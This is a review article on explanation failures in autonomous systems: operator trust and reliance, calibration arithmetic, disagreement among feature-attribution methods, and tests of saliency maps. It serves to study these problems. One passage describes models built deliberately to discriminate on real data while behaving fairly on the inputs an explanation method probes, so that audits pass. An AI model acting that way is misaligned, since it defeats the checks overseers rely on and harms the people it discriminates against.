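# Explanation failures in autonomous systems and their effect on operator trust

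## Operators, explanations and trust

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions without a human command for each. Examples include autopilots, driver-assistance systems, surveillance drones and software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, nowadays mostly with a language model choosing each step. A person usually supervises such a system and must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue. Supervisors can rarely inspect the system's workings while it runs, so they depend on an account of what it is doing and why, which may reach them through a display, a warning, a written report or the system's own messages.

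An explanation failure occurs when a person who needs an explanation does not get one that is true, timely, understood and usable. Interest in these failures comes from two fields. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked for decades why pilots and plant operators rely on faulty automation or switch off automation that works. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), their running hypothesis has been that understanding a system leads users to trust it. This hypothesis links explanation to understanding, understanding to trust, and trust to what the operator does, but each of these can occur without the next.

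### Who the operator is

An operator is a person responsible for directing or supervising a machine while it works, or for taking over from it, either on site or remotely. Operators' jobs otherwise have little in common.

Airline pilots, and drivers of cars that steer themselves on the motorway, sit at the controls and must take over when the automation reaches its limits, sometimes within seconds. They can check the automation independently through the windows, the instruments and the feel of the vehicle. Even an accurate explanation is useless to them if it takes longer to read than the situation lasts.

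A remote supervisor may oversee a dozen delivery robots or a group of drones from a control room. She sees only what the data link carries, and she is usually not watching the machine that will next require her attention. She first needs an alert that identifies that machine, and then enough of its recent history to intervene without having watched it.

Engineers supervise software agents largely by reading logs, changed files, and the agents' reports on their work, since there is no vehicle to watch. An engineer may have an hour to make a decision, but several agents together can produce more text than one person can read in a day. Much of the information about an agent's work also comes from the agent itself.

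A passenger in a driverless taxi is not an operator, because she has no duty to watch the car and no controls to drive it with. She may still want to know why it has stopped, and she may be hurt if it makes a mistake, but her trust determines only whether she gets in. A finding that explanations reassure passengers is therefore weak evidence of how explanations affect drivers who must be ready to take the wheel.

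The kind of explanation that helps an operator depends on how much time she has. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report focused mainly on military operations, says that people generally cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high. The committee expects operators under time pressure to decide mainly from what a display shows them in real time, and explanations to help mostly afterwards, by improving the operator's understanding of the system before the next occasion. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but it fits the pilot better than the engineer, who can often stop an agent and read.

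### What counts as an explanation

An explanation tells a person what a system did or will do and why. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He concludes from that literature that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. He calls the event that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the person had in mind the "foil".

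If a survey drone breaks off its route and flies back to base, "the battery is low" is enough explanation for an operator who expected it to carry on. An operator who wonders why it didn't land at a nearer site still has no answer, because a low battery would account for either choice. A designer who does not know which alternative the operator has in mind (the foil) has to guess it.

People usually expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected to fit what puzzled them, rather than the complete cause of an event. Miller therefore argues that displaying the whole chain of causes behind a decision is not enough to explain it, because the person reading it still has to select the relevant causes alone.

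Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Motley imagines a computer vision system that identifies targets for air strikes. The system confuses two buildings and designates the wrong one, which happens to also contain enemy combatants. Their presence is a reason in favour of the choice, but it does not explain the choice, because the system selected the building by mistake. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the action, which here was the confusion between the buildings. Operators who heard only the justification would have no reason to suspect an error, and the system could make the same mistake with a building that has other people inside.

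### Transparency, predictability and interpretability

Researchers use the terms for explanation inconsistently. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found a definition of explainability, explicit or implied, in only 56 of them. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines explainability, interpretability, understandability and comprehensibility separately, based mainly on whether the system provides information, meaning, a readable format or actual understanding. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of writing on the EU's AI Act, uses transparency as an umbrella term for both.

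A set of slides on the National Academies website lists the questions an operator has about a system: what it knows about the situation, what it is doing, why, what it will do in the near future, and what the limits of its performance are. Only the "why" calls for an explanation in the strict sense. A system can answer the other questions well without answering that one.

Transparency means showing the system's state, limits or plans, with or without reasons. An autopilot display that reads "descending to 5,000 feet" is transparent about what the aircraft is doing and about to do, but it doesn't explain the descent to a pilot who expected to stay at 9,000 feet. An explanation can also come without transparency. An investigator may use the flight recorder to explain a descent fully and correctly a month later, even though nothing on the display showed it at the time. The National Academies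 make a similar distinction, in which display transparency is provided in real time and explainability is retrospective. They allow for exceptions, since a system can also give its reasons before anyone asks.

Predictability is how well a person can tell in advance what the system will do. A delivery robot that halts for half a minute at the same kerb every time it passes is predictable but unexplained. Its supervisor can plan around the halt without knowing whether a map error or the paint on the kerb causes it, but if the cause is the paint, her forecasts will fail once somebody repaints the kerb. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as two demands on military AI: the system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

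An action can succeed without meeting either demand. Motley describes the match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which the program's 37th move in one game looked so strange that bystanders took it for a mistake. The move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An operator with the power to veto moves and only her expectations to go on might well have blocked it.

A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output, but its operator may still lack a useful explanation. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, reasoned by if-then rules and could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. The National Academies recount that these traces improved both trust and insight into the system's reasoning but were still unsatisfactory, because they rested on a narrow view of what people want from an explanation. A record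 of every reasoning step can contain more than the reader needs, in terms she does not use.

The reverse case, in which a system is explained but not interpretable, is now the common one. A large neural network is not interpretable, but after it makes a decision, a separate program can mark the part of the camera image that seems to have influenced the decision most. This post-hoc explanation may be short, clear and exactly what the operator asked for, but she cannot read the model to check whether the explanation is faithful.

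### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. An operator doesn't need to trust a machine if she can verify every output without effort, or if she has nothing at stake and so isn't vulnerable to it.

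Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See define it as an attitude to keep separate the steps of a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance is a behaviour, the last step in that sequence. An operator relies on a system when she accepts its action or advice, or leaves it in control.

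Operators' reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because she has no time to engage it. A supervisor of twelve robots may let one she distrusts keep operating autonomously because the other eleven keep her busy. Lee and See list workload and operators' confidence in their own skill among the factors besides trust that influence reliance. A trust questionnaire and a log of accepted recommendations therefore measure different things, and an experiment that finds an effect on one has not shown an effect on the other.

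Lee and See also divide the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An explanation mostly gives operators information about process, while a test record mostly gives them information about performance. Operators also infer one kind from another, for instance by expecting good results from a method that looks sensible, and they lose some trust when what they observe contradicts the inference. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. For example, an operator who has seen only good results has little other reason to trust the system after the first bad one.

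The terms for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguish use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For a single decision, overreliance means accepting the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

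Disuse can be a reasonable response to bad design rather than a sign of stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace them to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off on one healthy flight in a hundred. Over a thousand flights, the crews hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false, which gives them good reason to ignore the detector.

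The remaining term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks have not been automated. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so relying on automation too much or too little is not always the operator's fault.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Miller points out that when an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading the listener that a decision was correct may matter more than giving its true cause. The explanation's purpose then differs from the operator's goal of understanding the decision, even if the machine is good and more trust would lead the operator to rely on it.

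Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. This definition combines three properties that Lee and See describe separately. They use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether a person's trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

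People who are generally ready to trust do not necessarily calibrate their trust poorly. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. The result was unexpected, and Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to what the automation can do.

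Motley describes a scenario in which an operator is told that her machine teammate is 90% accurate, although it may fail every time in poor visibility. In a worked example based on this scenario, an object-recognition aid handles 100 cases, 90 in clear weather and 10 in fog. It is right in all the clear cases and wrong in all the fog cases. The operator on her own is right 70% of the time in either weather.

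| How the operator uses the aid | Correct in 90 clear cases | Correct in 10 fog cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on it | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Never relies on it | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Relies on it only in clear weather | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| Rejects it in fog and in half the clear cases | 76.5 | 7 | 83.5 |

An operator who takes the 90% figure at face value misjudges the aid's reliability in all 100 cases, trusting it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in fog. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is well calibrated to the aid overall but lacks specificity.

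The table follows from a short formula. Let *c* be the share of clear cases in which the operator accepts the aid's answer, and *f* the share of fog cases in which she does. The expected number of correct answers is then

70 + 27*c* − 7*f*.

If she always relies on the aid in clear cases, she avoids the 27 errors she would have made alone, but always relying on it in fog loses the 7 answers she would have got right. Suppose an explanation only makes her trust the aid more in general. She then relies on it more often in both conditions, and her total rises from 70 towards 90. An experiment that measured only trust and average accuracy would appear successful. But more trust cannot raise her total above 90, and an operator who already scores 97 can only do worse by trusting the aid more in fog.

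In the last row of the table, the explanation is so bad that the operator rejects the aid in half the clear cases as well as in fog. She avoids all of the aid's errors but still does worse than a colleague who never questioned it. With perfect caution in fog, she does better than that colleague only if she wrongly rejects the aid in at most 23 of the 90 clear cases.

These totals treat all errors alike, which real operators seldom can. The right amount of reliance depends on how serious the errors are as well as on the hit rate. If an error in fog is twice as serious as one in clear weather, the operator with the bad explanation does slightly better than the one who always relies on the aid. If it is four times as serious, an operator who never uses the aid also does better than the one who always relies on it.

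An explanation is worth having here if it helps the operator tell the two kinds of case apart. Transparency about the aid's limits may be enough, without any reasons. Anyone can see fog, so one line in the training manual saying that the aid fails in fog would take her to 97. Reasons become more valuable when the operator cannot see the condition that makes the aid fail, or when nobody has listed it. If the aid marks a patch of glare as the thing it recognised, she can reject its answer in a case that no manual covers. According to Motley, no manual can be complete, because nobody can test every combination of circumstances that a human and a machine may meet together, so some of the conditions in which the machine fails remain unknown.

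The arithmetic also works only if each case has a right answer that someone could look up. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply calibration far outside the settings where this holds. They describe a hiker who asks a decision tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's measurement was well placed but had little bearing on whether to take a short exposed path, wait, or turn back. In their view, calibration needs a known, stable standard of correctness and a fixed list of options and goals.

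Benk and Sokol accept the idea of matching trust to accuracy for well-defined problems, and they note that it arose from work on operators of automated systems in industrial settings. Their objection therefore applies less to a pilot holding an altitude, or a supervisor checking whether a robot has found the right door, than to an engineer who has given a software agent a loosely worded task. Whether the agent did the right thing may depend on preferences she has not yet settled, and until she settles them there is no accuracy figure for her trust to match.

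## Ways an explanation can fail

An explanation can fail at any step from the methods that produce it to the operator's decision. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish the methods that extract reasons from a model, the explanation built from their results, and the interface that presents it. They assign the methods to algorithm researchers, the explanation mainly to data scientists, and the interface to designers, developers and cognitive scientists. The operator then has to read the explanation and decide what to do. A specialist who checks only her own part may not notice a failure elsewhere.

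### From the cause to the decision

Suppose a delivery robot stops on a pavement because its map still shows a wall that builders have removed. Its remote supervisor can tell it to continue, send it another way, or call a technician. An explanation of the stop could fail her in seven ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | She needs an account and gets none | A robot icon that has stopped moving |
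| Too late or too long | She has to decide before she can read it | A 400-line planning log |
| False about what the system does | It misreports the action | "Proceeding slowly" |
| False about why | It names something that did not cause the action | "Waiting for a pedestrian", on an empty pavement |
| Plausible but unfaithful | It gives a good reason that did not produce the action | "Pavement is icy", which is true |
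| True but misread | She takes it to mean something else | "Obstacle ahead on map", which she takes to mean that the robot has seen an obstacle |
| True but no help in deciding | She understands it and still cannot choose | "No valid path found" |

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, examine explanations that come too late or take too long. They imagine an AI assistant that advises an air traffic controller on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The case is loosely based on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The imagined assistant's advice might be incomprehensible, take too long to understand, or change so often that the controller is always reading an old version. If she repeatedly cannot understand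 it, she may start to ignore the assistant (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). Larwood and colleagues did not test this engineering analysis on controllers.

False statements about what a system is doing are often the easiest to catch, since the supervisor can check a claim such as "proceeding slowly" against the robot's position. If the robot has a camera, she can also check claims about its surroundings, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Researchers have tested both kinds of false statement in a driving experiment, which is covered with the evidence on how failures lower trust.

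The error in the icy pavement explanation is harder to catch. Strictly, any unfaithful account presented as the cause is also an explanation error, because it misstates why the system acted. It has its own row because checking it against the world doesn't expose it. The pavement really is icy, and stopping on ice would be sensible. The mistake shows only in the supervisor's predictions. She expects the robot to move once the ice melts, but in the afternoon it is still there. The text that a language model writes before it acts can mislead an engineer in the same way.

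A faithful explanation can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the system uses its inputs. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of suppressor variables, which are inputs that are statistically unrelated to what a model predicts but help it remove noise from other inputs. Suppose a robot's camera signal is the sum of an obstacle signal and glare, and a separate light sensor measures only the glare. A model that subtracts the light reading from the camera signal recovers the obstacle signal exactly. A faithful explanation will give the light sensor a large weight. A supervisor may conclude that the robot has mistaken glare for an obstacle, when it is using the light sensor to avoid that mistake.

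Readers may also misunderstand an explanation without noticing. Afroogh and colleagues cite researchers' concern that people overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Technical training does not remove the problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists poorly understood explanation tools and could not use them effectively to debug models.

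"No valid path found" is true and easy to understand, but it does not address the alternative (Miller's "foil") that the supervisor has in mind. The pavement looks clear to her, so she needs to know why the robot found no path there to decide whether to override it.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that these failures cannot all be avoided at once for complex models, because a faithful account would contain more detail than a reader can follow. But an account can be faithful without being complete. "The map shows a wall here" leaves out nearly everything the robot computed, yet it correctly reports the cause, and the supervisor needs little more. Their argument is stronger when the cause cannot be stated both briefly and accurately, as may happen when a network combines thousands of pixels.

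### Explanation errors and action errors

A system's explanation of its action can be true or false regardless of whether the action was right. In the table below, an operator has ordered a targeting system to designate building A. The system is supposed to check both the roof's shape and the coordinates.

| | Right action: it designates A | Action error: it designates B |
|---|---|---|
| **True explanation** | "Roof and coordinates match A." It checked both. | "Roof matches A. Coordinates not checked." The operator can see the fault and stop it. |
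| **Explanation error** | "Roof and coordinates match A." It checked only the roof. | "Roof and coordinates match A." It checked only the roof, and the operator has no warning. |

The same message appears in three of the four cells, so the operator cannot tell from the message alone which one applies. If the system designates A after checking only the roof, nothing goes wrong immediately, but she now believes that it checks coordinates and may rely on that check in a street where all the roofs look alike.

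The table works only if people judge an action against the task and the information available at the time, regardless of what happens afterwards. In Motley's wrong-building case, from the Brookings article, the order was to designate building A, but the system designated building B. Anyone judging by results would wrongly put this case in the left-hand column, because the strike hit enemy fighters.

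The row depends on the explanation given for the strike. If the system reports that the roof and coordinates match A, the case belongs in the bottom right cell, with two errors and a successful mission. It also belongs there if a reviewer later claims that the system chose the building because of the fighters inside. If nobody gives an explanation, the case does not fit in the table, which sorts only explanations that someone has received. The table also misses late and unhelpful explanations, because they may be true.

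Hidden faults of this kind distort the system's record. Suppose the system picks the wrong building in 50 of every 1,000 designations, in a district where half the buildings hold enemy fighters. About 25 of the 50 wrong buildings will also hold fighters and be counted as successes, so the recorded error rate is 2.5% instead of 5%. If the unit then moves to a district where only one building in ten holds fighters, about 45 of the 50 mistakes will hit buildings with no fighters and be counted as errors. The recorded rate rises to 4.5%, although the system has not changed.

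A faithful explanation of each designation would have exposed all 50 mistakes in the first district, including the 25 or so recorded as successes.

### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution is a common way to produce post-hoc explanations of neural networks. It scores each input, such as a sensor reading or an image pixel, by how much it contributed to a particular output. For images, software usually displays these scores as a heat map.

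Most such methods compare the actual input with a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual choices of reference, which include an all-zero input, an average input and a blurred copy of the image. The method then divides the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference among the input's individual features.

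There are several ways to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. One is to replace an input with its reference value, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Another is to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The results can differ widely even with a single input, as Sarpong and Commey show with the example of a braking vehicle.

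Suppose the vehicle's braking score depends only on the strength *x* of a radar echo:

score = 1 − e^(−5*x*).

The score is about 0.993 when the echo is at full strength (*x* = 1) and 0 when there is no echo (*x* = 0), so the echo accounts for the entire score. But the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, with a gradient of about 0.034, so a display based on the gradient would show the echo as nearly irrelevant. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 1, which gives about 0.993.

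Both numbers are correct. The gradient shows that a slightly weaker echo would hardly change the score, while integrated gradients compares the actual echo with no echo. An operator who sees "radar: 0.03" without knowing which comparison produced it could easily conclude that the vehicle braked for some other reason.

### Two sensors and one braking decision

With two inputs, methods can disagree even when they use the same reference. Consider a vehicle that brakes if its radar or its camera reports an obstacle, and suppose both do. Write *v* for the output when only the listed sensors report an obstacle, with 1 for braking and 0 for driving on:

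*v*(neither) = 0, *v*(radar) = 1, *v*(camera) = 1, *v*(both) = 1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution the inputs are the players. The method adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the output when it joins, and averages over every possible order. Two sensors have two orders. If the radar joins first, it changes the output from 0 to 1, and the camera then changes nothing. If the camera joins first, the radar changes nothing. The radar's Shapley value is therefore

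½ × [*v*(radar) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(camera)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

The camera also gets ½, and the two values add up to 1, the full difference between braking and driving on.

Another method starts with both sensors reporting and removes one at a time. Without the radar's report, the camera still makes the vehicle brake:

*v*(both) − *v*(camera) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The camera's score is 0 for the same reason. Every number is right, but one method gives each sensor half the credit for the braking and the other gives them none.

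Each method has a reasonable justification. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. The credits must add up to the whole output, interchangeable inputs must get equal credit, an input that never changes anything must get none, and when two games are added together, each input's credit must be the sum of its credits in the two games. In the braking example, removing one sensor at a time breaks the first condition, but it correctly tests whether each sensor's report was necessary. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a Shapley value for predictive ability as a weighted average of removal scores, taken over all the smaller sets of inputs. Removing one sensor in the braking example uses only the term of that average in which the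 other sensor is already present.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same structure to criticise removal methods. When either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum, removing one has no effect, so these methods underestimate the importance of both. But an operator may want to know that removing one input has no effect, because it means the vehicle can lose one report and still brake.

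An operator could not learn from the Shapley values whether the system brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle or only when both do, because the values would be the same under both rules.

| Rule | Shapley values (radar, camera) | Removal scores (radar, camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Brake only if both sensors report an obstacle | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

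Suppose mud then covers the camera and it stops detecting anything. Under the first rule the vehicle still brakes when the radar detects an obstacle, but under the second it drives on. The explanation assigns each sensor one half in both cases, so an operator who takes this to mean "each sensor supplied half of what was needed" will wrongly expect the first vehicle not to brake.

Removal scores have a different weakness because they can't distinguish sensors that back each other up from a sensor that is irrelevant. If the vehicle also has a rain sensor that plays no part in braking, removing any one of the three sensors changes nothing. The operator sees three zeros and might decide that the vehicle braked for no reason. The Shapley values would be ½, ½ and 0, which correctly exclude the rain sensor.

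So she should not conclude from either pair of numbers alone that the braking was unjustified or that the vehicle needs both sensors. A sentence would serve her better: "Radar and camera both report an obstacle, and either report would have been enough to trigger braking." To judge whether something was in the road, she would also need to know how reliable the sensors are and whether the same conditions could make both wrong.

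An engineer who knows the rule can write this sentence directly. If the rule is hidden in a neural network, she can find the redundancy by removing both reports together, which changes the output from 1 to 0. With many inputs, testing every combination takes a lot of computation, because each added input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so practical methods usually test a sample.

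Equal shares do seem natural to people. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a study in which 34 participants divided a 60-point rise in a patient's risk between fever and cough, and the most common answer was an equal split. This shows which division people find fair, but it is weak evidence that they would predict the system's next action correctly, because equal shares fit both braking rules.

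The shares also depend on how engineers count the inputs. If the vehicle has a second camera that always gives the same reading as the first, any one of the three sensors is enough to trigger braking. Each comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a share of ⅓. The radar's share falls from ½ to ⅓, although the second camera adds no information. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different figures, depending on whether the auditors count a duplicate variable separately.

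Methods that replace inputs one at a time may also have to test the model on unrealistic combinations, such as radar data showing a lorry and a camera image showing an empty road. Such combinations may never have appeared in its training data. Kumar and colleagues object that the model's response to these artificial cases affects the explanation, even though it may have little to do with the real case. They describe work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by one explanation method. The explanations made the models look fair.

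### Disagreement in practice

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods in their jobs. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared less about the exact scores than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

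Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. These specialists had time to compare results. An operator who sees the output of only one method will not know that another method would have given a conflicting explanation.

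Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions, such as the reference and the meaning of a missing input. Otherwise, it reflects the methods' different choices. They recommend that researchers report those choices with every attribution. This would help an engineer choose a method before deployment, but an operator in a moving vehicle needs someone to have already chosen a method that suits the decision she has to make.

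### Testing heat maps by randomising the model

Some heat maps hardly depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a heat map for a picture using a trained image classifier. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change substantially.

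Maps based on plain gradients changed when parts of the network were randomised, as did those from GradCAM, a method that marks broad regions of the image. Two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. An outline of a bird in one of these maps may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph, so it isn't good evidence that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

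Visual inspection was a poor way to judge the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the shape of the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map. But randomising the top layers had already scrambled which pixels counted for or against the classification, and the correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation had fallen to about zero.

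In a second test, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, which the networks could achieve only by memorising them. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a zero as positive evidence.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later showed that pure noise does very well on the weight test. A method scores well if its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, and two maps of unrelated noise have almost none. A noisy method can therefore score higher than a more informative one.

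They also showed why a faithful map may have to stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. Suppose the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture. Random weights in the upper layers cannot restore information that never reaches them, so the output still does not depend on the grass, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after. In their experiment on a standard image network, they kept the first 12 layers intact and randomised the rest, and the lake, the grass and other plain areas remained irrelevant. The argument is weaker when the randomisation reaches the bottom of the network, because no learned layers remain to preserve the pattern.

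Binder and colleagues ran a different test on Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight randomisation test. They covered the regions that each method's map marked as most important with a blurred copy of the image, and measured how the classifier's output changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients. They conclude that nobody should use weight randomisation alone to rank or reject explanation methods, though they accept that a good explanation should depend on what the model has learned.

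Researchers still use the randomisation test, and its results depend heavily on how they measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the network's last three feed-forward layers left one method's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but their structural similarity fell to roughly 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for a medical image classifier with built-in heat maps. After full randomisation, the overall similarity of the maps was still 0.963 out of 1, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. An operator who looks only at the brightest patches would therefore see an almost entirely different explanation, despite the high overall score.

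A heat map that passes the test may still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is hard to establish because the true cause is usually unknown. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Bastings and colleagues that solves this by planting a cause. Bastings and colleagues add certain words to a text classifier's training data as shortcuts to the right answer, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the explanation ranks those words near the top. Engineers could test a targeting system in a similar way by training a copy on images in which a painted mark identifies the right building. If the heat map doesn't highlight the mark, the explanation method has failed on a known cause. If it does highlight it, the engineers still don't know whether it would reveal a cause that nobody planted, such as two roofs of the same shape.

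## Why little is known about designing explanations for operators

Engineers can check on their own whether a heat map picks out a planted cause, but they have to show the map to people to find out whether an operator can read it and act on it. Most researchers who publish explanation methods don't run such tests, and those who do often use people and tasks unlike those in a cockpit or a control room.

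### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers that test explainability with people. They spent three months refining a search of the Scopus database with a professional librarian. The search found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of them also had terms suggesting an evaluation with people, such as "user interview". The researchers checked these 253 by hand. They judged 16 to be off topic and found no test with people in another 109. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included such a test.

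The 0.7% figure counts the other 18,001 papers as untested, although nobody read them. The search left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. It also found only papers that used a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list, which included "test", "evaluation" and "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study with 40 participants".

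Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but the error could be larger. They cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one paper in five had an evaluation with users. That is nearly 30 times 0.7%. They also cite two smaller surveys. One found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The other, by Miller and two co-authors, found none in 23 workshop papers from 2017.

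The 0.7% is therefore best read as a minimum. Even by the most favourable of these counts, about two papers in three propose an explanation without testing it on users. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 review that looked specifically for studies with people, found 97 from the previous five years. It reports that these studies made hardly any use of cognitive or social science.

### Who takes part and what they are asked

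Many of the 128 papers with a human test recruited college students, although some explanation methods are meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. A student may misread a cockpit explanation that a pilot would understand, so a study of students can make an explanation look worse than it is. But *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a simulator study of 25 pilots in which the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect automation failures. Researchers therefore can't assume that professionals would do at least as well as students.

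Some papers did test experts, but only two or three per paper. If 40% of pilots would misread an explanation, there is still about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that three pilots picked at random would all read it correctly. The chance is higher if the three helped design the explanation, since they already know what it is supposed to mean.

According to Suh and colleagues, many studies asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others had them choose between the new method's explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. These questions measure whether people approve of an explanation, which they may do even when it is wrong. For example, the remote supervisor of a stopped delivery robot may find "Waiting for a pedestrian" clear when there is no pedestrian. A better test would be to ask her what the robot will do once the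 pavement is empty, then compare her answer with what it does.

Trust questionnaires can also miss differences in how well a system performs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases from one of five sets, and the system's accuracy differed between sets. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and filled in a general trust questionnaire at the end. Which set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case ratings but only 0.2% in the questionnaire scores.

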